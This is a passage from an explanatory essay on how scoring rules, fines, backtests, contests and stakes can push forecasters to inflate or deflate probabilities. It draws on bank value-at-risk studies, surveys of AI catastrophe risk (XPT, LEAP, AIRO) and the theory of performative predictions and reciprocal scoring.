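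Equitable scores can also reward exaggeration when forecasters have to give a single amount or category. Researchers often use an equitable score called **SEEPS** (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) to grade rain forecasts from physics-based and AI weather models. SEEPS divides rainfall into three categories, "dry" (up to 0.2 mm), "light" and "heavy", and sets the boundary between light and heavy according to the local climate.

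Taggart and Loveday imagine a weather system crossing nine places with different climates. The forecaster has the same beliefs everywhere: a 65% chance of rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm, and an average of 2.9 mm. The forecast with the best expected SEEPS score nevertheless depends on the place:

| How often it rains there | Best forecast under SEEPS |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% of days | Heavy (more than roughly 6 mm) |
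| 50% to 60% of days | Light |
| 70% to 90% of days | Dry |

SEEPS favors these answers because it rewards forecasts of whatever has become more likely than usual. Heavy rain is still unlikely in the dry places, but much more likely than on a normal day. In the wet places, a 65% chance of rain is lower than normal, so the forecaster scores best by predicting a dry day. A weather model can therefore improve its SEEPS score by producing too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

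Supporters of equitable scores have argued that these scores discourage bias, partly by making the spread of forecasts resemble the spread of actual weather. Taggart and Loveday tested this in a simulation where the forecaster's beliefs were perfectly calibrated. The single-number forecasts that optimized equitable scores varied more than the observations, while forecasts of the average varied less. The spread of the average forecasts was closer to that of the observations, whether the weather was easy or hard to predict.

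Taggart and Loveday don't call the SEEPS forecasts dishonest, because a forecaster who has to reduce a range of possibilities to one number needs to know which number the grader wants. They recommend deciding which number to ask for, then choosing a score for which that number is the best answer. For example, if the grader asks for average rainfall, the forecaster should say 2.9 mm in all nine places. Under SEEPS, someone who read a forecast of "dry" would need to know the local climate to realize that the forecaster thought it would probably rain.

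## Which ways of scoring AI risk reports reward inflated numbers?

A scoring method rewards inflated numbers if a purely self-interested forecaster does best by reporting a higher probability than they believe. Several methods that look like sensible ways to discourage underestimates have this flaw, but small changes fix some of them.

### Multiplying the loss after a failure

Suppose a grader thinks misses matter more than false alarms and multiplies the loss by k whenever the failure happens. The expected loss becomes:

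k · p · L(q, 1) + (1 − p) · L(q, 0)

Dividing this by kp + 1 − p gives the ordinary expected loss of someone with a different belief, and under any strictly proper score that belief is the best report:

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The forecaster should therefore report k times the odds they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should report 9.2% if k = 10 and 50% if k = 100. The heavy-rain example in the previous section follows the same formula. Grading only after disasters is the extreme case, in which k is infinite and the best report is 100%.

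Multiplying the loss after a failure by ten also multiplies the part that depends on the reported probability, whereas adding a fixed 9, as in an earlier example, leaves that part unchanged. With the multiplier, reporting a higher probability reduces the loss by ten times as much as it would otherwise if the failure happens, and increases the loss by the same amount as before if it doesn't.

The multiplier also distorts comparisons between forecasters who report honestly. Suppose 30 of 1,000 AI systems fail, and three assessors give every system a failure probability of 0.1%, 3% and 10% respectively. With k = 10, their average Brier losses are 0.299, 0.283 and 0.253, so the assessor whose estimate matched the failure rate scores worse than the one whose estimate was more than three times too high.

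A grader can fix this by doing the inflating. The forecaster reports q, the grader converts it to kq / (1 + (k − 1)q), and the multiplied loss applies to the converted number. An honest report then turns into exactly the number that minimizes the expected loss. For the Brier score, the result is:

- k(1 − q)² / (1 + (k − 1)q)² if the failure happens
- k²q² / (1 + (k − 1)q)² if it doesn't

This is a strictly proper score with the weight w(c) = 2k² / (1 + (k − 1)c)³. With k = 10, the weight falls from 200 at a threshold of 0% to 0.2 at 100%, so the score penalizes underestimates more than equal overestimates. The assessor who reported 3% now has the lowest loss (0.229), followed by those who reported 0.1% (0.294) and 10% (0.336).

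The next table shows both versions for a forecaster who believes 1%:

| k | Best report without the conversion | Best report with it | Regret at 0.1% ÷ regret at 1.9% | Regret at 0.1% ÷ regret at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Brier) | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 1% | 1.35 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 6.9 | 0.98 |

The regrets are for the converted score. Even with k = 100, that score penalizes a tenfold underestimate of a 1% risk slightly less than a tenfold overestimate.

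*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) studies this kind of construction, which combines a proper loss with a conversion between the forecaster's number and a probability. It shows that once a grader has fixed the losses for both outcomes, only one conversion makes the combination proper. For the multiplied Brier loss, that conversion turns a reported number v into the probability v / (v + k(1 − v)), so 9.2% becomes 1% again.

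Converting reports before scoring them is safer than leaving the multiplier alone and telling readers to convert the published numbers down. The second approach works only if every forecaster has worked out which report scores best. With k = 10, readers would convert an honest 1% into 0.1%, a tenfold underestimate.

Scoring rules can also reward inflated numbers by accident. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and several related forecasting websites wasn't proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability.

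Averaging scores over time can reward inflated numbers. Suppose a question asks whether a system will fail within 100 days, closes as soon as it does, and gives each forecaster the average of their daily Brier scores. The first day's report determines the whole score if the system fails that day, but only a hundredth of it if the system never fails. For a forecaster who believes the chance of failure is 10%, with every day equally likely, this has the same effect as multiplying the first day's score by about 5.2 when the system fails. Reporting about 37% on the first day therefore gives the best expected score.

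### Thresholds and fines

A score with a single threshold is proper, but it doesn't penalize inflating an estimate that is already above the threshold, as the release example showed, or deflating one that is already below it. Above the threshold, any small reason to sound alarmed is therefore enough to make a higher report the better choice. Reid and Williamson prove that only a strictly proper score penalizes being on the wrong side of every possible threshold. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score makes a single-threshold score strictly proper, although the incentive to be honest may be weak.

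Fines can do more damage. Suppose a regulator uses the Brier score but adds a fine of 1 whenever a system fails after its assessor reported less than 1%. An assessor who believes the risk is 0.1% has these options:

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (honest) | 0.000999 | 0.001 | 0.001999 |
| 1% | 0.001080 | 0 | 0.001080 |

Raising the report to the 1% bar increases the expected Brier loss by 0.000081 and reduces the expected fine by 0.001. There is no reason to report more than 1%, since the fine no longer applies at that level. A fine of just over 0.081 would have been enough to make raising the report worthwhile.

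Under the Brier score, anyone who believes the risk is between about 0.0098% and the 1% bar does best by reporting 1%. A reader who sees "1%" then can't tell a risk of one in a hundred from a risk of one in ten thousand. The fine distorts reports less under the logarithmic score, because that score puts more weight on low thresholds. With the same bar and fine, only assessors who believe the risk is between about 0.32% and 1% would do best by reporting 1%.

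The regulator can keep the fine and remove the incentive to inflate by adding a small charge for false alarms. With a bar of 1% and a fine of 1, the charge is 1/99, or about 0.0101, whenever an assessor reports at least 1% and the system doesn't fail. An assessor who believes the risk is 0.1% then expects to lose 0.001 by reporting below the bar and about 0.0101 by reporting 1%. The two expected losses are equal only for an assessor who believes the risk is exactly 1%. Together, the fine and the charge form a single-threshold score, so adding them to the Brier score leaves it strictly proper.

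### Tests that count only excess failures

A reviewer might skip scores and check whether too many systems failed. For example, the reviewer could reject an assessor's reports if the reported probabilities gave less than a 5% chance of at least that many failures. An assessor who reports 100% for every system always passes, because there can't be more failures than systems.

A smaller exaggeration can be enough. Suppose 1,000 systems fail independently, each with a 1% chance of failure. An assessor who correctly reports 1% has nearly a 5% chance of failing the test, while one who reports 2% has less than a one in a million chance and faces no penalty for overstating the risk.

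Bank regulators have used a test like this since the 1990s. A bank's **value-at-risk** (VaR) is an estimate of how much its trading portfolio could lose in a day. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the VaR on only 1% of days, and a day when they do is called an exception. Regulators use the VaR to calculate how much capital the bank must hold, then count exceptions to check whether the VaR was too low.

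Current Bank for International Settlements rules apply a multiplier of 1.50 to banks with zero to four exceptions in 250 days, where an exception is a day when losses exceed the bank's value at risk (VaR). The multiplier rises to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten or more. A correct VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, so a bank with none gets the same multiplier as a bank with about the expected number. A bank with a correct VaR also has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions through bad luck. If it raised its VaR until losses exceeded it on only 0.5% of days, that chance would fall below 1%.

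Some banks seem to have overstated their VaR by far more than that. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. They found two exceptions where 74 were expected, and estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%.

The one-sided test allowed banks to overstate their VaR, but it doesn't explain why they did so when a higher VaR required them to hold more capital. If they had cared only about the test and the capital charge, they should have used more of their allowed exceptions. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (Wang and Deng, 2006), an earlier study of the same six banks, calculated that the Bank of Montreal could have cut its VaR by 80% and had only ten exceptions in 1,268 days. That is about two a year, well within the limit of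 four if they were evenly spread.

Wang and Deng suggest that investors and clients might see any exception as a sign of danger, and that banks might fear the regulator's reaction even to exceptions the rules permit. An AI assessor whose reputation would suffer after any unexpected failure might feel the same pressure to report high numbers, but would face no capital charge for doing so.

One explanation that doesn't involve strategy is that banks add up their risks from shares, currencies and interest rates without allowing enough for how rarely these all go wrong together. Pérignon and Smith (2010), in *Diversification and Value-at-Risk*, tested this on major US banks and found no systematic error of that kind. Lin and Qin, in *Do banks underestimate VaR diversification?*, also found no support for it in the US, but they found that Canadian banks tended to report smaller diversification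 effects than a model based on past correlations implied. This error may therefore explain part of the Canadian result.

Another possible explanation is that banks compared VaR with the wrong profit figures. VaR describes the risk of the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but the daily profit figures often include fees, commissions and gains from trading during the next day. Steady fee income can shrink a loss enough that it no longer exceeds VaR and so isn't counted as an exception.

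*The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2011) draws on the annual reports of the 200 largest US and international commercial banks. Fewer than 6% tested their models on profits free of these extras. Those banks averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, compared with 3.18 for the whole sample. The extras don't always hide exceptions, because trading during the day can also make profits more volatile. At the Spanish bank La Caixa, they reduced the number of exceptions from eight to three in 2007 but raised it from five to nine in 2008.

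The Canadian data seem to include such income. Wang and Deng found that the Bank of Montreal lost money on trading on only 28 of 1,268 days, which would be remarkable for a portfolio exposed only to market movements. They also had to read the figures off graphs in annual reports, because neither the banks nor the regulator would supply the data. Their reconstructed graphs closely matched the originals, however.

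Calm markets may also have contributed to the overstatement in the Canadian sample, which ended before the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that large US banks' VaR was too high before and after the crisis but too low during it, because the banks' models adjusted very slowly to changing markets. These studies show that a one-sided test can leave large overstatements unchallenged for years, but not how much of the overstatement the test caused.

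Newer tests often still check only for under-reported risk. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) lets a regulator monitor expected shortfall, the average loss on a bank's worst days, and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false rejection, but it gathers evidence only of under-reporting. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) treats it as a defect that some existing one-sided tests also rejected overly cautious forecasts.

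Overstating risk doesn't help a bank pass a test that compares forecasts by score, because it worsens the bank's expected score. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) proposes such a test, which compares a bank's forecasts with those of a standard method. The bank passes the lenient version unless its forecasts are demonstrably worse, but to pass the strict version it must show that they are better. A reviewer could likewise compare each AI risk assessor with a default estimate, though either version needs enough failures to show a difference between the assessor and the default.

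### Prizes, cutoffs and a choice of questions

A proper score doesn't guarantee honest reports if forecasters care about rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Reporting slightly more than 90% would raise their estimated chance of winning to 80%, because they would then win if the event happens.

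When failures are rare, the same reasoning favors low numbers. An assessor who puts the chance of failure at 2%, and expects a rival to report 1%, wins with an honest report only if the system fails. Reporting 0.9% instead wins if the system doesn't fail, which the assessor considers 98% likely.

In a crowded contest, the incentive can reverse. Suppose an assessor believes the chance of failure is 1%, while 998 rivals report zero and one reports 5%. If the assessor also reports zero, they tie for first with the 998 rivals when the system doesn't fail, which gives them about a 0.1% chance of winning a random draw. If they report just over 5%, they win outright when the system fails, which they think has a 1% chance of happening, so their best report is more than five times what they believe.

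Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science website Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. Landgraf modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A contest that picks its winner without randomness provably cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. A lottery in which better scores earn better odds solves this problem. With two assessors, each one's chance of winning could be 50% plus half the amount by which their score exceeds the other's. A higher expected score then always means a higher chance of winning, so honesty is optimal whatever the rival does.

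For rare failures, however, the incentive to report honestly is tiny. If the lottery uses the Brier score, an assessor who believes 1% and reports 0.1% reduces their chance of winning by only 0.004 percentage points. Running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries makes the best forecaster more likely to win. But this version assumes that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. AI systems built in similar ways may share the same flaws, so this assumption could easily fail.

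A bonus for reaching a cutoff can also push reports in either direction, as two examples with the Brier score show:

- If the bonus requires a loss below 0.00005 on a single system, an assessor who believes 1% can't earn it honestly, but a report of 0.7% earns it 99% of the time.
- If the bonus requires beating a reference forecast of 1% by at least 0.1, nobody can earn it unless the system fails, and even then only with a report of at least 6.2%.

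Letting assessors choose which systems to assess creates a problem that their reported probabilities won't reveal. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip any question that is less certain than usual, even if they know its exact probability. If an assessor's average is 0.0099, the expected score for a known 1% risk, then assessing any system with a risk between 1% and 99% is expected to worsen that average, so the assessor has a reason to avoid the systems that most need attention.

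Measuring each assessor against the crowd doesn't fully solve this. Sempere and Lawsen show that when a platform adds up these relative scores, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the average forecast than by skipping the question. If many people do this, the average responds more slowly to new information. Contests based on relative accuracy also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. A grader can keep assessors from choosing their questions by assigning them all the same systems, but they can still copy each other if they can see each other's reports.

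### When the forecaster has a stake in the number

Assessors may care more about a report's effects than its score. A safety organization might attract more funding by reporting a high risk, while a developer might be able to release a system sooner by reporting a low one.

Suppose the forecaster gains b for each unit by which q rises, and each unit of loss under the score costs them λ. Reid and Williamson show that the expected loss changes at a rate of (q − p)w(q) as the report rises. The forecaster keeps inflating until the extra loss cancels the extra gain, which happens when:

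q − p = b / (λw(q))

The distortion is therefore smaller when the score has a larger weight at the reported probability. With b/λ = 0.02, the Brier score's constant weight of 2 gives a distortion of one percentage point, so someone who believes 0.1% reports 1.1%. MacKay's earthquake score has the weight w(c) = 1/c, which gives a distortion of 2% of the reported number, so the same person reports 0.102%.

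A forecaster who gains from a low number underreports the risk instead. Under the Brier score, the distortion is again one percentage point, so anyone who believes the risk is 1% or less reports zero. Under w(c) = 1/c, someone who believes the risk is 0.1% reports 0.098%, and no stake of this kind can push the report to zero.

The comparison depends on how each score is scaled. Multiplying the Brier score by 500 would make it as resistant as the earthquake score at a probability of 0.1%, but 500 times as resistant at 50%, because the earthquake score concentrates its resistance at low probabilities.

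When real stakes are large, the charges needed to discourage underreporting may be too high to collect under either score. In the earlier release example, a regulator delays any system with a reported risk above 0.1%, at a cost of $1 million. Suppose the developer pays for the delay, believes the risk is 0.2%, and considers reporting 0.1% to avoid it. Under the Brier score, underreporting adds only one millionth to the expected loss, so the regulator would have to charge $1 trillion per unit of loss to discourage it. The earthquake score would require about $2.6 billion per unit, and a failure after a report of 0.1% would then cost the developer about $18 billion. Few developers could pay that, and a developer that expects a failure to bankrupt it has little reason to fear the charge.

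Bank regulation also provides evidence of deflated numbers. A bank that reports a lower VaR needs less capital immediately, while the penalty for too many exceptions comes later, if at all. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied large banks in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Correct VaR figures would have produced about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The actual average was 0.09 before the 2007–2009 crisis, 1.52 during it and 0.15 afterwards.

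Banks had more exceptions after losing capital. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 over the whole period. This could be because banks short of capital had worse models, not because they deliberately understated their risk. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks just above and just below the regulatory limit of four exceptions a year. Banks just above the limit had less to lose from further exceptions because they already faced many of the consequences of crossing it. They had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it.

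Slow models could explain some of that gap, since they tend to produce exceptions in clusters, but the link between low capital and exceptions remained after Begley and colleagues controlled for earlier exceptions. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) looked at loans that several banks had made jointly and found that the banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates. Differences between borrowers can't explain that result, because the banks were lending to the same ones.

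Banks can understate their risk without inventing a number. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative modeling methods. Banks that used a more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator. An AI developer could likewise lower its estimate by choosing which tests to run or which threats to include, and each choice might look defensible.

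A stake in the event can also distort reports, even if nobody acts on them. A risk-averse developer that would lose money in a failure can hedge by reporting a higher probability, which reduces its scoring loss if the failure happens. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) includes hedging among the practical problems of paying people for their beliefs in economic experiments.

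### The best report under each choice

These are the best reports for a self-interested forecaster who believes the probability of failure is 0.1%:

| Evaluation choice | Best report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brier or logarithmic loss | 0.1% | Rewards honesty |
| The same, plus a fixed loss after any failure | 0.1% | Rewards honesty |
| Loss multiplied by 10 after a failure | 0.99% | Rewards inflation |
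| The same, but the grader converts the report first | 0.1% | Rewards honesty |
| Single threshold at 0.05% | Anything above 0.05% | Makes inflation free |
| Brier loss, plus a fine of 1 for a failure after a report below 1% | 1% | Rewards inflation |
| The same, plus a charge of 1/99 for a false alarm at or above 1% | 0.1% | Rewards honesty |
| Test that counts only excess failures | 100% | Rewards inflation |
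| Prize for the best score, or a bonus at a cutoff | Depends on the rivals or the cutoff | Can reward inflation or deflation |
| Lottery with odds based on a strictly proper score | 0.1% | Rewards honesty, but weakly |
| Average Brier loss on systems the assessor chooses | No report, if the assessor's usual systems are safer | Hides riskier systems |
| Brier loss and a gain from higher reports (b/λ = 0.02) | 1.1% | Rewards inflation |
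| Weight 1/c and the same gain | 0.102% | Rewards slight inflation |
| Brier loss and an equal gain from lower reports | 0 | Rewards deflation |
| Weight 1/c and an equal gain from lower reports | 0.098% | Rewards slight deflation |

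## How can an AI catastrophe forecast be scored if the catastrophe may never be observed?

Published forecasts of an AI catastrophe extend as far as 2100, and most give it a low probability. A grader who waits for outcomes will probably see no catastrophe for decades, which is only weak evidence about who was right. If a catastrophe does happen, the grader may be unable to score the forecasts. The alternatives are to score forecasters on events that come sooner, or to score them by comparing their forecasts with one another's.

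### The estimates so far

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 forecasters were domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports their median forecasts for AI.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to two other groups, experts and AI models. The experts answered in the ninth wave of a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel had 339 experts in 2025, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The AI models' answers appear on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the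 institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September.

These are the median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more:

| Forecasters | Date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 88 superforecasters | October 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT, 30 AI experts | October 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
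| AIRO, four AI models | September 10, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) used four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. Their estimates differ a good deal. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

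The XPT medians for human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Hadshar also lists other authors' estimates, which range from 0.0005% for extinction to 10% for a broader "existential catastrophe", both by 2120.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It is a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously over several rounds, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments took no new precautions. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, about 70 times the LEAP median for 2030.

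But the two surveys define a catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues define it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. LEAP uses the same $100 billion threshold to define a smaller-scale harm. Saeri and colleagues also report means instead of medians, so a few very high answers affect their results more. They caution that their figures summarize expert belief and aren't calibrated frequencies.

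AI developers often describe catastrophic risk in words such as "low", which a grader can't score. "Low" could mean 0.01% or 5%, and if a failure occurred, those estimates would have logarithmic losses of 9.2 and 3.0 respectively. To make the rating scorable, the developer has to supply a number, a deadline and a resolution rule that defines what counts as a failure.

Resolution rules need more detail than people tend to expect. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

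### When the catastrophe stops the scoring

Suppose a grader scores every system that doesn't fail, but scores a failure only with probability s. A disaster could destroy the records or the grading organization, or leave nobody who cares about a forecaster's score. On average, this multiplies the loss after a failure by s, so the previous section's formula gives the best report under any strictly proper score:

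q = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

If the forecaster believes the probability is 10% and s is 0.1, the best report is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. For small probabilities, the best report is roughly s times the forecaster's actual estimate. If s is zero, the best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes.

The value of s is zero for extinction but could be fairly high for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The AI experts in the XPT gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction by 2100, so on their numbers roughly a quarter of catastrophes would leave no one to score the forecasts. If graders scored all the others, s would be about 0.75, and an expert who believed 12% would do best by reporting 9.3%. But the incentive depends on the forecaster's own view of s, so someone who expects a forecasting prize to be worthless after 800 million deaths will behave as if s were much lower.

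If the grader knows s, the probability that a failure will be scored, they can correct for unscored failures by multiplying the loss by 1/s whenever a failure is scored. Using the wrong value of s still distorts the forecast. For example, if the grader assumes s = 0.1 but the forecaster expects 0.5, a forecaster who believes the probability of failure is 10% will report 36%. If s is zero, no multiplier helps because failures are never scored.

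Long deadlines can push reported probabilities up instead. A question about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 resolves as soon as one does, but otherwise stays open until 2100. Suppose a forecaster discounts future scoring losses by 2% a year and expects any catastrophe to come about halfway through the period. The scoring loss after a catastrophe then weighs about twice as much as the loss without one, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% reports about 10%. There is no reason to expect this to cancel the downward pressure exactly.

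### How much can a grader learn from nothing happening?

Even with perfect record-keeping and honest forecasters, rare events teach slowly. Suppose one assessor gives every system a 0.1% chance of failure and another gives 1%, and no system fails. Each quiet outcome is 0.999/0.99 times as likely under the lower report, a ratio of about 1.009. For the evidence to favor 0.1% by a factor of 20, the number of independent outcomes n has to satisfy:

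(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 ≈ 331

About 330 systems without a failure would favor a forecast of a 0.1% chance of failure per system over a forecast of 1% by a factor of about 20. One failure would favor the 1% forecast by a factor of 10, canceling the evidence from about 254 systems that didn't fail. Favoring 0.01% over 0.1% by the same factor of 20 would take about 3,330 systems without a failure.

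The outcomes also have to be independent, which rules out the easy ways of getting a large sample. AIRO produces new forecasts every week for several deadlines, but one decade without a catastrophe settles hundreds of those forecasts at once and counts as little more than a single observation. Outcomes from separate AI systems wouldn't be fully independent either if the systems shared flaws.

If no AI catastrophe happens, a grader will learn little about which forecasts in the first table were better. No catastrophe by the end of 2030 would favor LEAP's 0.3% over AIRO's 0.47% by a factor of 1.002. No catastrophe by 2100 would favor the XPT superforecasters over the AI experts by a factor of 1.11, while a catastrophe by then would favor the experts by a factor of 5.6.

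In the meantime, forecasters who never expect anything to happen can look skilled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and that individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't occur.

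### When the report changes the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, an AI risk report can affect the outcome it predicts, because it is supposed to change what people do. If a developer reads a high probability estimate and adds safeguards, the safeguards may prevent the failure and make the forecaster look too pessimistic.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Let f(q) be the probability the forecaster would believe after publishing the report q. An honest report is a fixed point, where f(q) = q, so the forecaster still believes the number after people have reacted to it. A forecasting problem can have several fixed points. In an example about a newspaper's AI that predicts bank runs, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points because worried readers withdraw their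 money.

Proper scores no longer guarantee that honest reporting is best when people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score there are situations in which the only honest report isn't the best one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best report is almost never a fixed point (a report that still matches the forecaster's beliefs after accounting for those reactions), except for reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

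Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of failing if the assessor reports no risk, and each percentage point in the report prompts enough protection to lower that chance by half a point. Then f(q) = 0.10 − 0.5q, until the chance reaches zero. Under the Brier score:

| Report | Chance of failure after the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 6.7% (honest) | 6.7% | 0.062 |
| 17.5% (lowest loss) | 1.25% | 0.039 |
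| 20% | 0% | 0.040 |

Forecasters normally can't affect the part of the Brier loss that comes from the event's own uncertainty, here f(1 − f). This forecaster can reduce it by frightening people into preventing the failure, and the reduction is larger than the penalty for reporting an inaccurate number. The public might welcome the extra protection, but readers can no longer assume that the reported number is the forecaster's actual estimate.

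The incentive reverses if alarm makes the failure more likely, as in a bank run. If a report of q makes the chance of failure f(q) = 0.05 + 0.5q, the honest report is 10%, but a report of zero has the lowest expected loss, even though the chance of failure would then be 5%.

A fixed penalty after every failure also stops being harmless once the forecaster can affect the outcome. In the first example, an extra penalty of 9 after a failure raises the best report from 17.5% to 20%, at which failure becomes impossible.

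For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there is a known limit on how strongly people react to a forecast, a suitable proper score can keep the best report as close as the grader likes to the probability that results from it. The stakes must then vary enormously across probabilities. With the exponential kind of score they use, keeping the gap within one percentage point in the example above would mean changing the weight about 150-fold for every ten percentage points of probability. A forecaster would care a great deal about accuracy in one part of the range and hardly at all in another.

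With three or more outcomes, such as "no harm", "serious harm" and "catastrophe", no proper score can make the gap between a forecast and the probabilities that result from it arbitrarily small. When reactions to the forecast are weak, the gap grows at least in proportion to their strength. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the best report under the Brier score was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

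Another approach is to stop the forecaster from choosing a report for the reaction it will cause. In the first example, the forecaster could start from zero, note that the chance would then be 10%, revise the report to 10%, note that the chance would fall to 5%, and continue through 7.5% and 6.25% until the numbers settle at 6.7%. At each step, the forecaster treats the current probability as given and reports it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some ways of training AI models work like this, and that a prediction market gives similar results if each trader has only a small influence on the price. A human assessor who wants a good score would have to follow the procedure voluntarily.

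### Forecasts about the option nobody chose

Risk reports often compare options, such as releasing a system now or delaying it. The developer picks one, and nobody finds out what the other would have led to.

In the earlier release example, a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the assessor believes the chance is 0.08% with immediate release and 0.01% after a delay. If the assessor reports both honestly, the developer releases the system immediately, and the assessor's expected Brier loss is 0.0008. If the assessor reports 0.2% for immediate release, the developer delays, so that forecast can never be checked against an outcome. The grader scores only the forecast for the delayed system, and the expected loss falls to 0.0001.

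According to Oesterheld and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm identified this incentive in 2010. Othman and Sandholm's work and a later paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, to avoid it, the score must in some sense align with the decision maker's utility. For example, the developer could give the assessor a small share of its overall result, including the costs of delays and failures, so that the assessor gains only by steering the developer to the better option. This payment rewards good advice more than accurate probabilities. In the example, the assessor would earn the same by reporting 0.08% or 0.05% for immediate release, because both lead to the same decision.

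Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that decision makers choose partly at random. If a decision maker takes every option with some known probability, the grader can divide each score by the probability of the option taken, and the forecasts for all the options then count equally on average. This could work for website layouts, but for AI systems it would mean sometimes releasing one that looks too dangerous. With a 5% chance of a $1 billion failure, releasing such systems one time in a hundred would cost $500,000 per system assessed, on average. The grader would also have to multiply those rare scores by 100, so luck would play a large part in any ranking.

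Forecasts for different scenarios have the same weakness. LEAP's experts gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08% if it is slow. AIRO's model forecasts for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption of faster-than-expected progress over the next six months. At most one scenario in each pair will happen, so the difference between the two forecasts can never be scored.

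### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and report its best estimate, the best way to predict that estimate is to do the same.

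But patterns of behavior other than careful research are just as stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious modeling and say 500 million, all run a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by switching alone. If the forecasters know that at least one of them will always do careful research, and expect such research to lead to the same answer, only the first pattern is stable.

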